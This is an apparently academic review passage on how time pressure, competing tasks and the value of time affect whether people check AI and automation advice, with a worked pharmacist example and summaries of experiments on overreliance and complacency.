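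These formulas depend on the early minutes of a check being the most productive. Suppose the pharmacist has to log in to a separate laboratory system before seeing anything useful, so that the brief check catches only 30% of errors and is worth 1.5 points. As ρ rises, the full check remains better than the brief one until ρ reaches 2, when neither check is worth the time. The pharmacist should therefore go straight from full checks to none. Lijo's AI reviewers made a similar switch in the other direction. As the stated error rate rose, they went from checking nothing to checking everything, near the point where the costs in the prompt broke even.

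### What sets the price of a minute?

In a queue, a minute spent on one case delays all the others. If nine orders are waiting and each loses 0.2 points per minute of delay, ρ is 1.8 and the pharmacist should make a brief check. With four orders waiting, ρ is 0.8 and the full check is best. With fifteen, ρ is 3 and neither check is worthwhile. This calculation is crude because it ignores orders that have not arrived yet.

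Checking lengthens the queue, a longer queue raises the opportunity cost of reviewers' time, and a higher opportunity cost reduces checking. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate the level at which these effects balance. In one illustration, they make risky drafts more common. The opportunity cost roughly triples, and the risk at which a draft becomes worth checking rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of an error would have got some scrutiny before, but now gets none. This result is uncomfortable because busy periods often bring the hardest cases too.

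A reviewer with no bias and no feeling of mental effort would still check less when the queue is long, if they put scarce time where it does the most good. So if hospitals found that pharmacists check less when the queue is long, the finding would fit the opportunity-cost account without testing it.

The prediction also depends on who has to deal with a missed error, and when. Suppose the error harms nobody but takes the pharmacist 100 minutes to fix, on a day that is just as busy. The loss L is then 100 × ρ, so ρ appears on both sides of the rule and cancels. A full check takes 2 minutes and saves 4 on average, whatever the workload. Lijo's model measures both checking and missed errors in minutes, so workload has no effect on how much its reviewers should check. We should expect workload to reduce checking most where errors affect someone else, such as a patient or another department, or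 where the reviewer deals with them at a quieter time.

A pharmacist does not calculate any of this. If the mind estimates ρ from the average reward rate, and that average changes as slowly as the one Otto and Daw fitted, hurried checking should persist for several minutes after the queue has emptied. If reviewers respond instead to the work they can see, the hurried checking should stop as soon as the queue empties.

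### The predictions

Six predictions follow from the rule and from the account's claim about feeling:

1. Checking falls as competing work gains value, even if the case is no harder and there is no deadline.
2. Reviewers shorten their checks before they abandon them, provided that a short check catches a good share of the errors.
3. High stakes protect checking. Tripling L has the same effect on the best check as cutting ρ to a third.
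4. Confidence in the AI removes checking, even when the reviewer has time to spare.
5. A heavier workload raises acceptance of the advice where accepting is the quickest course, and raises neglect of it where consulting it is an extra step.
6. The same check feels worse when valued work is in view.

Some evidence on the effect of stakes in people comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was 50 cents. An explanation drawn on the maze also reduced overreliance, which fits the rule if the explanation made the AI's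 route quicker to check. In another study, such explanations made no difference on easy mazes, where people could find the exit by themselves with almost as little effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants a fixed number of mazes to solve, so the larger bonus raised the stakes of each maze without making time more valuable. Stakes and the value of time often rise together. On a day when every order in the pharmacy is urgent, both L and ρ might double. The full check is then worth 8 points and has an opportunity cost of 4, the brief one is worth 5 and has an opportunity cost of 2, and the pharmacist should do the same as on an ordinary day. High stakes are a reason to check a case more carefully only if that case matters more than the work it delays. Because participants had no second task, the study tested the rule's prediction about stakes but not its prediction about the value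 of time. Any theory in which people weigh effort against reward predicts the same result.

The fifth prediction affects how studies of workload should be interpreted. The pharmacist's recommendation is already on the screen, and a click accepts it. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided, by contrast, might have to open another window to see the AI's assessment. If this takes half a minute and corrects a mistake worth 100 points in 2% of scans, consulting the AI gains an average of 2 points per scan and is worthwhile until ρ reaches 4. Above that, the radiologist should ignore the AI. Both professionals are saving time in the same way, but the pharmacist's additional mistakes are overreliance and the radiologist's are underreliance. A researcher who pooled the two might find that workload has no effect on agreement with AI.

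Only the last prediction concerns the feeling of effort, which the account was built to explain. If Kurzban and colleagues are right, two minutes with the same chart should be more unpleasant when a second screen lists the waiting orders than when that screen is off. Laboratory results give little reason for confidence in this prediction, particularly if the waiting work is valuable but dull. The effect would also be easy to miss in a real pharmacy, because someone who responds to the unpleasantness by skipping checks may truthfully report at the end of the day that the work took little effort.

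### Why a deadline is different from a price

A hard deadline makes some checks impossible, whereas more valuable uses of the time make them not worth doing. If the pharmacist has to answer within 90 seconds, they cannot do the two-minute check, even with an empty queue and a patient's life at stake. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* treats such a deadline as a budget of time or attention that rules out the more intensive kinds of checking and pushes workers towards delegating more or verifying less.

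A reviewer may behave the same way in both cases. *Inferences under time pressure* (2008) reports experiments in which people looked up information on a computerised board before making a judgment. Some were under pressure because being slow lost them opportunities, and others because each choice had a time limit. Under high pressure, the strategy that best described both groups was to use the most important piece of information that distinguished the options and ignore the rest. Under low pressure, people weighed up all the available information. We therefore could not tell which kind of pressure a pharmacist was under by watching them glance at one test result and click.

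In the worked example, raising the stakes by tripling L at a ρ of 3 brings back the full check. Under the 90-second limit, however, the pharmacist can do no more than the brief check, whatever L is. Studies of deadlines and AI advice therefore provide only indirect evidence about the opportunity-cost account, unless the deadline left enough time for the check that people skipped.

A deadline for a whole batch is different, because a minute spent on one order is unavailable for the others. Suppose the pharmacist has 30 minutes for 20 orders. The best plan is to check 10 fully and 10 briefly. An extra minute is worth 1.5 points, because it would turn a brief check into a full one. With only 15 minutes, the best plan is to check 15 briefly and leave 5 unchecked, and an extra minute is worth 2.5 points. Most deadlines at work are probably of this kind, so the reviewer can spend ten minutes on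 one alarming case and take the time from the others.

*When time is money* (1996) reports computer simulations in which looking only at the most important attribute was a very good strategy when delay was costly. Participants in its two experiments generally adapted to the cost of delay, but did worse when their instructions conflicted with it. Under this time pressure, people whose goal was accuracy had a lower expected payoff than people whose goal was to save effort. A manager who tells reviewers to be careful without shortening their queue may be creating the same conflict.

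### What the other theories predict

Several theories besides the opportunity-cost account predict that a busy reviewer will check less. The oldest is that attention has a limited capacity. *Is Attention Really Effort?* quotes Daniel Kahneman's 1973 version, in which there is a general limit on mental work but people have considerable freedom in dividing their capacity among tasks. This theory is hard to distinguish from the opportunity-cost account by behaviour alone, because people could choose to give more of their capacity to the most rewarding task. But unlike the opportunity-cost account, it does not imply that a given check feels worse when another task is more rewarding.

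The theories can also be true together. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats energy, opportunity costs and the limits of the processing system as separate constraints on performance. It adds a fourth, that the processing units that do effortful work gradually weaken when used for too long, and argues for combining all four. The table shows each theory by itself, in its simplest form, for a reviewer with an optional second task that competes with the review for attention.

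| Theory | Second task pays more: amount of checking | Second task pays more: felt effort of an identical check | Second task gets harder for the same pay: amount of checking | Queue empties after a long shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | Falls | Rises | Same or rises, because the alternative is less attractive | Checking recovers at once and feels easier |
| Limited capacity | Falls if attention moves to the second task | Same | Falls if the reviewer does both at once | Checking recovers at once |
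| Depletion | Same | Same | Falls later in the session | Checking stays low until the reviewer rests |
| Fixed cost of control | Falls | Same | Same or rises, because the alternative takes more control | Checking recovers but feels no easier |
| Error avoidance | Same | Same | Same or rises, if the second task now brings more mistakes | Same, unless mistakes become rarer |

The depletion row describes the original theory. The current version, in which people conserve the resource, could also predict less checking when the second task pays more.

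Error avoidance is hard to apply to AI advice because its predictions depend on which mistakes reviewers notice. It predicts that someone who notices they keep misreading charts will stop checking and accept what the AI recommends, while someone who has just learned that they accepted bad advice will check more. There is also some doubt about whether error avoidance fully explains why people avoid effort. *Effort avoidance is not simply error avoidance* (2020) follows up an experiment in which people chose between walking routes that combined a narrow or a wide gap with digits to memorise, and argues that it does not.

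Raising the stakes of the case would not help separate the theories, because nearly all of them allow people to try harder when more depends on it. Comparing the first two columns is more useful, because only the pay for the second task differs between them. If people check less when that pay rises, this would count against simple depletion and error avoidance. Only a change in how an identical check feels would favour the opportunity-cost account over a fixed cost of control, as with the dull phone and the exciting one.

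### An experiment that would separate them

Such an experiment has to hold the deadline and the difficulty of both the cases and the second task constant, vary only the payment for the second task, and measure both checking and felt effort. Parts of this design have precedents. In *Decision Under Risk, Time Constraints, and Opportunity Costs*, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2016) reduced participants' payoffs the longer they took over a risky decision. But this gave participants nothing else to do with their attention, so a test of this account needs a real second task.

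Participants could review 40 AI recommendations in a session of fixed length and spend the remaining time sorting messages in a second window. They would have to click a button to see the evidence for each recommendation, so the computer could record whether they opened it and for how long. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, each person would see only two bad ones, which is too few to measure overreliance, so the experiment has to record checking directly.

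The payments are four times those in the worked example, and accepting a wrong recommendation costs $4. If people sort four messages a minute at 1 cent each, ρ is 4 cents a minute. A full check then brings a net gain of 8 cents and a brief check 6 cents, so the full check is best. At 3 cents a message, ρ is 12 cents a minute, and the full check loses 8 cents while the brief one loses 2 cents. Each participant would work at both rates in randomly ordered blocks, after enough practice to learn how often the AI is wrong and what a check can catch.

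Measuring felt effort requires separate cases in which everyone does the same amount of checking. In these cases, the evidence should open by itself, and the message window should be locked but still visible. Everyone would study the evidence for two minutes, answer questions about it, and then rate how effortful and how unpleasant this was, since one rating can change without the other. Similar scores on the questions at both rates of pay would suggest that they had concentrated equally hard. Hiding the message window in half of these cases would show whether the competing work has to be visible to affect felt effort.

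Researchers would need to check that the better pay had drawn people to the messages before reading much into unchanged ratings. Dora and colleagues' experiments on leisure fell short at this step. The study would also need about 200 participants to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the two pay rates.

The nearest existing result is discouraging for the account: *On task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs* found no effect of pay. But that experiment measured speed and accuracy, and a reviewer can also decide how much evidence to look at. One null result is weak evidence, but the most likely outcome is that better-paid messages would reduce checking while a two-minute check would feel about as hard as before. That would support the checking rule and a fixed cost of control. An enjoyable game in the second window,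 paying the same as the messages, might well change the result if temptation is what makes work feel harder.

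## How does time pressure change the use of AI advice?

Time pressure usually makes people accept more AI advice, including wrong advice, when the advice is on the screen from the start. Its effects are weaker and less consistent when people have to give their own answer first. None of these experiments was designed to test the opportunity-cost account. Most impose a deadline, which can make checking impossible, whereas the account concerns what else a person could do with the time. The results can fit the account's predictions, but few of the experiments could have refuted them.

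In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For one alien, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. The AI recommended a medicine and named the intermediate step, such as low blood pressure, so participants could check the recommendation against the rules. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

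In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. About half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second timer discouraged checking by turning red and running into negative numbers after 60 seconds, but people could still carry on.

One group always saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle. A second group always answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of advice with the puzzle, advice after answering and no advice, and a fourth group worked without AI. Choosing the best medicine scored 1, and choosing the less effective one scored 0.5. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as giving the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or not the best.

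| Group | Seconds per alien, no timer → timer | Overreliance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| Mixed | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| No AI | 86 → 44 | – | 0.66 → 0.51 |

The timer clearly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's advice before answering. The increase was smaller and less certain when they answered first. Scores hardly fell in either group because the AI was right more often than not. Accuracy fell considerably among people working without AI.

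In the mixed group, the timer cut response times from 60 to 43 seconds when the advice came first and from 95 to 66 seconds when it came second, but overreliance did not rise. Even without a timer, these participants overrelied on advice that came first more than people who always received it that way. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to scarcity, since people seem to rely more on advice they get only some of the time.

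### Advice first or answer first?

Whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgment determines how much work they can avoid by accepting it. In the pharmacist's example, a full check takes 2 minutes and is worth 4 points, so it is worthwhile only until ρ, the value of a minute in points, reaches 2. If the pharmacist has to enter a dose before seeing the recommendation, and working it out also takes 2 minutes, accepting the recommendation can no longer save those minutes. Comparing the two doses might take another 15 seconds, which, for the same 4 points, is worthwhile until ρ reaches 16.

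Thinking independently takes just as long before or after seeing the AI's advice, but people who must answer first can't skip it unless they guess. They also spend that time when the AI is right. Swaroop and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the people who overrelied most on the AI scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same in either order, but were slower when they had to answer first.

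Without a deadline, seeing AI advice before or after making a decision may make little difference to speed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had participants read X-rays and showed them the AI's findings either immediately or after they had made their own diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues report that the two orders took equally long, which is similar to what they found in their own groups without a timer. They also cite the study when raising the concern that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay too little attention to good advice.

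In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer spatial reasoning and count estimation problems before seeing an AI's suggestion. They varied how long people could study a problem before answering and how long they could then consider the suggestion. The effect of study time depended on the kind of problem. People generally kept their initial answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion.

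This fits the prediction that a heavier workload will make people neglect advice that takes an extra step to use. Someone who has already answered can finish fastest by keeping that answer. But a short time limit may also leave people unable to understand the suggestion, in which case the value of their time would not explain why they neglect it.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied a longer task with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked 393 people to read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's settlement offer. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, while people in a pilot study without a time limit had taken 20 minutes on average. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents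 and judgments about their trustworthiness, and lost points for errors.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the session | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it near the end. With 30 minutes, those who started alone had higher averages, though no single difference between groups was statistically reliable. The overall change in pattern between the two time limits was statistically reliable.

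People who started with the chatbot did not read much more when they had more time. They consulted few additional documents while writing, and those who had the chatbot throughout remembered the main points of about two documents, compared with three for people who never had it. This resembles the prediction that people who are confident in the AI don't check it even when they have time. The chatbot's first summary may also have fixed their view of the case. Zhi and colleagues found no misrepresentations when they tested the chatbot, so the experiment is evidence about lost reading and thinking rather than overreliance.

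### When haste helps

Accepting more advice can improve decisions if people would otherwise reject too much of it. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

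Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe research in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, people complied and did as well as the aid or better, so the pressure reduced underreliance. In Tunstall and Rice's own experiment, this benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

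These habits can outlast the pressure. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students used an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had to hurry in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had more time to overrule the aid. Swaroop and colleagues saw something similar in an earlier experiment, in which 159 people worked in five-minute shifts with and without a timer. After people had worked with the timer, they kept answering quickly without it. This may be why the timer did not reliably increase overreliance on advice that came first (51% without it, 56% with it).

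If people judge the value of time from a slow running average of their earnings, as Otto and Daw's model assumes, some hurried behaviour should persist for several minutes after time pressure ends. But the simpler explanation is that people learned a quick method that worked and saw no reason to give it up. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by testing whether the hurry fades over the next quarter of an hour.

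People may also seek out automation when they are short of time. In an experiment on planning military strikes, people called on the automation more often under time pressure, although their strategies did not change significantly (Boussemart, 2009, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*). A planning tool can do work that the planner would otherwise do by hand, so calling on it may save time. The result therefore need not contradict the prediction that busy people neglect advice they have to ask for, which is based on the assumption that consulting the AI is an extra step.

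### Pathologists, face matchers and officers

Few of these participants made such decisions for a living, but in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience. The professionals estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a figure that helps laboratories decide whether a genetic test will be reliable. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

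Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (the second estimate equals the first) to 1 (it equals the AI's). Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. But the AI led people to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one equally often, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) in each condition. A judgment counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, though with so few cases that difference is only suggestive.

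The increase in reliance is also less certain than it appears, because the scale ignores the direction of a change. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50%, and the pathologist's second estimate is 20%. This counts as a reliance of 0.25, although the pathologist moved away from the AI's estimate. If hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, measured reliance can rise without the AI having any more influence. In a regression by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's estimate had more weight under time pressure (0.48 against 0.41), but noisier first estimates could also produce this result.

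*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, gives almost the same reliance figures, apparently from the same 560 assessments, so it is not a replication. It also reports that confidence hardly changed under time pressure (3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, on a five-point scale), so pathologists who relied more on the AI when hurried may not have noticed any loss of certainty.

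In another recent experiment, participants had no chance to check the advice because of the time limit. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people recruited online saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair had disappeared, they said whether the two faces belonged to the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces only briefly, but even with this help they did worse than the system alone, and its errors misled them.

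Participants could not look at the faces again, so their greater reliance on the system was not a decision to check less. They had poorer evidence of their own and gave more weight to a system they knew to be accurate, which would make sense even if they had no other use for their time. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to measure overreliance precisely. In an earlier version that Hua and colleagues ran with easier faces, the effects were not statistically significant.

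Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack, with or without AI advice. They report no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had only 4 seconds, and less responsible when they had the AI's help. But the attack rate is a poor measure of reliance on the AI, because if the AI recommended attacking in some cases and holding back in others, people could follow it much more closely without attacking more often overall.

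In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) studied a task with clearer right answers, in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Salatino and colleagues report that people caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds rather than 25.

### Higher stakes instead of less time

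*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) compares time pressure with the risk of losing money. Participants with a time limit relied more on AI advice and used it less appropriately. Those who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice than people under ordinary conditions. The extra time is consistent with reviewers weighing the cost of checking against its benefits, since higher stakes should then make them check more. But people with money at risk were less accurate overall and no better at telling good advice from bad.

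Another experiment with unmanned vehicles, reported in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, let participants verify the advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. When more money depended on a decision, they verified more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, as the checking rule predicts. They also reported a higher workload, but they were doing more checking, so this does not show that the same check felt worse. As with the larger bonuses in the maze study, any theory in which people weigh effort against reward would predict the extra checking.

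### Was anything competing for the time?

A limit creates pressure only if people need more time than it gives them. A survey in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this point to Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015). In a study of 197 people that it describes, the measure that best captured the effect of time pressure was the missing time as a share of the time required:

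(time required − time available) / time required.

Zhi and colleagues set a 10-minute limit, half the time their pilot participants needed. Hua and colleagues displayed pairs of faces for 2 seconds, almost two-thirds less than the 5 or 6 seconds unhurried people take to compare two faces. In the alien puzzles, the recommended 60 seconds was about a fifth less than the 76 seconds taken without a timer by people who saw the advice first.

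The experiments also differed in whether people could return to the evidence and whether they had another use for the time.

| Study | Could people examine the evidence after seeing the advice? | What people rated | Competing use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Yes, even after the timer ran out | Difficulty of the whole task | More aliens |
| Zhi and colleagues | Yes, until the session ended | Their own critical thinking | The rest of the essay |
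| Rosbach and colleagues | For up to 10 seconds | Confidence | None provided |
| Hua and colleagues | No | Confidence | None provided |
| Salatino and colleagues | For 4 seconds at most | Responsibility | None provided |

None of these ratings measures how effortful or unpleasant a check felt. Tatasciore and Loft measured perceived workload, which is closer. But a deadline makes people work faster, which could itself raise the workload rating, so a higher rating under pressure would not show that the same check feels worse when time is worth more. These studies therefore do not test the prediction about felt effort.

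The studies also provide little evidence on whether people shorten their checks before abandoning them. An average of 41 seconds could come from everyone checking more briefly, or from some people checking fully while others accepted the advice at once. Researchers need to record what people look at to distinguish these possibilities. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had participants uncover parts of an X-ray image with the mouse, which showed how much of it they had inspected before deciding. Hua and colleagues cite a medical search experiment in which people with an automated aid searched the images less when they had less time.

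Swaroop and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring the value of time, because every minute spent on one alien was a minute lost for the others. At the average speeds and scores in the advice-first groups, a participant would earn about 12 points in 20 minutes without the timer and 22 with it. But people without the timer had the same 20 minutes and the same instruction to treat as many aliens as possible, so they had just as much to gain from working faster. Even so, people given advice first spent little more than half as long on each alien with the timer, finishing well within the recommended 60 seconds. The timer may have made them notice what they lost by being slow, which could fit the opportunity-cost account if the mind had been underestimating that loss. Or they may simply have taken the timer as an instruction to hurry.

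## How do competing tasks change the checking of AI advice?

A second task usually makes people worse at catching an automated system's mistakes, and a queue of waiting customers makes them more willing to accept an algorithm's advice. But the main experiments changed how much other work people had or how reliable the automation was, and none changed only the value of that work. So they can't show whether people check less because their attention runs out or because they have a better use for it, which is the opportunity-cost explanation.

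The research began with simulated cockpits. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer in 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

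After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine alternated in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was or whether its reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues called this lapse in monitoring "complacency". Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

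When the routine raises no alarm, that is in effect advice to do nothing, although nobody in the simulation received a written recommendation. Following that advice during a malfunction is overreliance, and looking at the instruments is a form of checking.

### Too little attention, or a better use for it?

Suppose steering takes 60% of a person's attention, managing the fuel 30% and watching the instruments another 30%. The total is 120%, so the person has to neglect something, most likely the instruments, because a machine is already monitoring them. A person who only has to watch the instruments needs just 30%. On this account, people miss failures because their tasks demand more attention than they have.

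The opportunity-cost account gives the same result without any shortage. Suppose each look at the instruments has a 1% chance of catching a failure, and catching one is worth 100 points, so a look is worth 1 point on average. If the aircraft drifts during the look and this loses the person 2 points, they should keep steering. If there is no aircraft to steer, the look replaces only a moment of daydreaming and is probably worthwhile.

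The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the added steering and fuel tasks used up attention and also gave people something more valuable to do than look at the instruments. Paying people more for accurate steering, without making it any harder, would have changed only the value of steering.

The timing is a little more informative. Participants had the same three tasks from the first minute, so a fixed shortage of attention should have caused misses from the start. The difference between the groups after 20 minutes suggests that people were learning how far they could leave the routine unmonitored. The opportunity-cost account allows for this, since Kurzban and colleagues expect people to revise their estimates of a task's value as they work. But a theory of scarce attention can also allow for it, if people learn where to direct their limited attention.

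The effect of constant reliability is hard to explain with either. In the checking rule, how closely people check depends on the chance that the advice is wrong. A routine that alternates between good and bad fails about as often as the average of a constantly good one and a constantly bad one. The rule therefore predicts that people would monitor it about as closely as the constant routines, but they caught many more of its failures.

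*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers a third explanation. A connectionist model is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability and the effect of task complexity. It also reproduces the benefit of a known remedy, handing the automated task back to the person from time to time. These effects might arise because a person learns to do nothing after dozens of uneventful minutes, while a changing routine or a period of manual control interrupts that learning.

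If complacency is mostly a learned habit, people should keep missing failures for a while after the competing work ends. The opportunity-cost account predicts a quicker recovery, though not an instant one if people judge the value of their time from a running average that updates slowly.

### The same tasks without the aid

Another simulation shows that people can have enough attention for all their tasks and still stop looking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

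The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
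| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid had the same joystick, map and gauges, yet they missed almost none of the six events. Most people could therefore steer and watch the gauges at the same time, so a simple shortage of attention cannot explain why students with the aid missed two out of five. The aid reduced the benefit of looking at the gauges. Students without it had to notice every event themselves, while those with it had to notice only the few it didn't announce, so most of their looks would have given them no new information.

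The checking rule predicts that, but it also implies that people stop looking because they have something better to do with their attention. Students with the aid did not follow the target significantly better in the joystick task, though it was the obvious place to use that attention because it ran continuously and needed the most. They may have daydreamed instead, which Kurzban and colleagues count as an alternative, but Skitka did not measure that.

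Overconfidence in the aid does not explain the misses either. Students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, but it actually announced 94%. If they had acted on that belief, they would have watched the gauges more closely than the aid's true reliability required.

The value of time is an even less convincing explanation for why students followed the false recommendations. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was elsewhere on the same screen. A check that takes a second or so should be worthwhile unless time is extremely valuable. Perhaps students had got used to pressing whichever button the aid named.

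Students in the two groups reported equal difficulty and equal effort. The effort questions asked whether they had tried to improve their tracking and to respond faster on every trial, so the answers measured how hard students tried rather than how effortful the tasks felt.

### Prescribing with alerts that may be wrong

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) studied a job much closer to the pharmacist's. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. An independent pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

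In three of the scenarios, the prescribing software gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine. In three others, it gave no alert about that medicine and a false alarm about a safe one. In the last three, the alerts were off. The instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told students always to double-check. Students could easily open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen. These alerts were much simpler than modern AI advice, but students had the same choice between accepting them and looking at the evidence.

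The short scenarios listed three medicines and the long ones listed eight. In three of the short scenarios, the software interrupted students while they were reading about a drug. They had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before they could go on.

| Scenario | Missed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Missed it: correct alert | Missed it: wrong alerts | Withheld a safe medicine after a false alarm |
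|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 46% | 8% | 79% | 69% |
| Short, with an interruption | 55% | 8% | 79% | 59% |
| Long | 48% | 9% | 75% | 64% |

The wrong alerts did a lot of harm, but neither the interruptions nor the longer lists made students reliably more likely to follow them.

Competing work may still affect checking. Students had to finish the dose calculation whether or not they returned to the drug reference, so abandoning the check would not have freed any time for the calculation. The interruption also appeared while students were reading, so it reached only those who had already started to check. It may have disturbed their memory, but it did not give them a better use for the next minute, as a phone that keeps ringing until the pharmacist puts the chart down would.

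The longer lists did change how students checked. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses computer logs from the same experiment, excluding the interrupted scenarios. Students were about as likely to open the reference page for the dangerous medicine in a long scenario as in a short one, but they spent 19.5% of their time on reference pages in long scenarios, compared with 33.6% in short ones.

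Students took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds on a short scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds on a long one. Multiplying these times by the percentages gives about 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. These figures are rough, because the percentages are averages and cover only scenarios in which students opened the reference. Still, consistent with the second prediction, students seem to have checked each medicine more briefly when the list was longer, rather than giving up on checking.

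Each entry on a long list was also less likely to be the dangerous one (one in eight, versus one in three), which is another reason to spend less time on it. So the pattern fits the checking rule, but we cannot attribute it to the value of the students' time.

The logs also show that when the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine, fewer students opened its reference page than when there were no alerts. When the software flagged the medicine correctly, about as many students opened the page as when there were no alerts. The most likely explanation is that students treated the lack of an alert as a sign that a medicine was safe.

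Of the students who consulted the page that contradicted a false alarm, 46% still withheld the safe medicine. This suggests that the pharmacist's example was not too pessimistic in assuming that a brief check catches half of the errors. Students who avoided errors spent a larger share of their time reading, though this may be partly because better-informed students knew what to look for.

### Overreliance with nothing else to do

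These results seem to conflict with the finding that people monitor automation well when it is their only task. Most of the prescribing scenarios had no second task, yet students relied heavily on the alerts. Lyell and colleagues note that researchers have found such reliance in some single tasks but not in others, and suggest that it may depend on how complex the automation is to verify.

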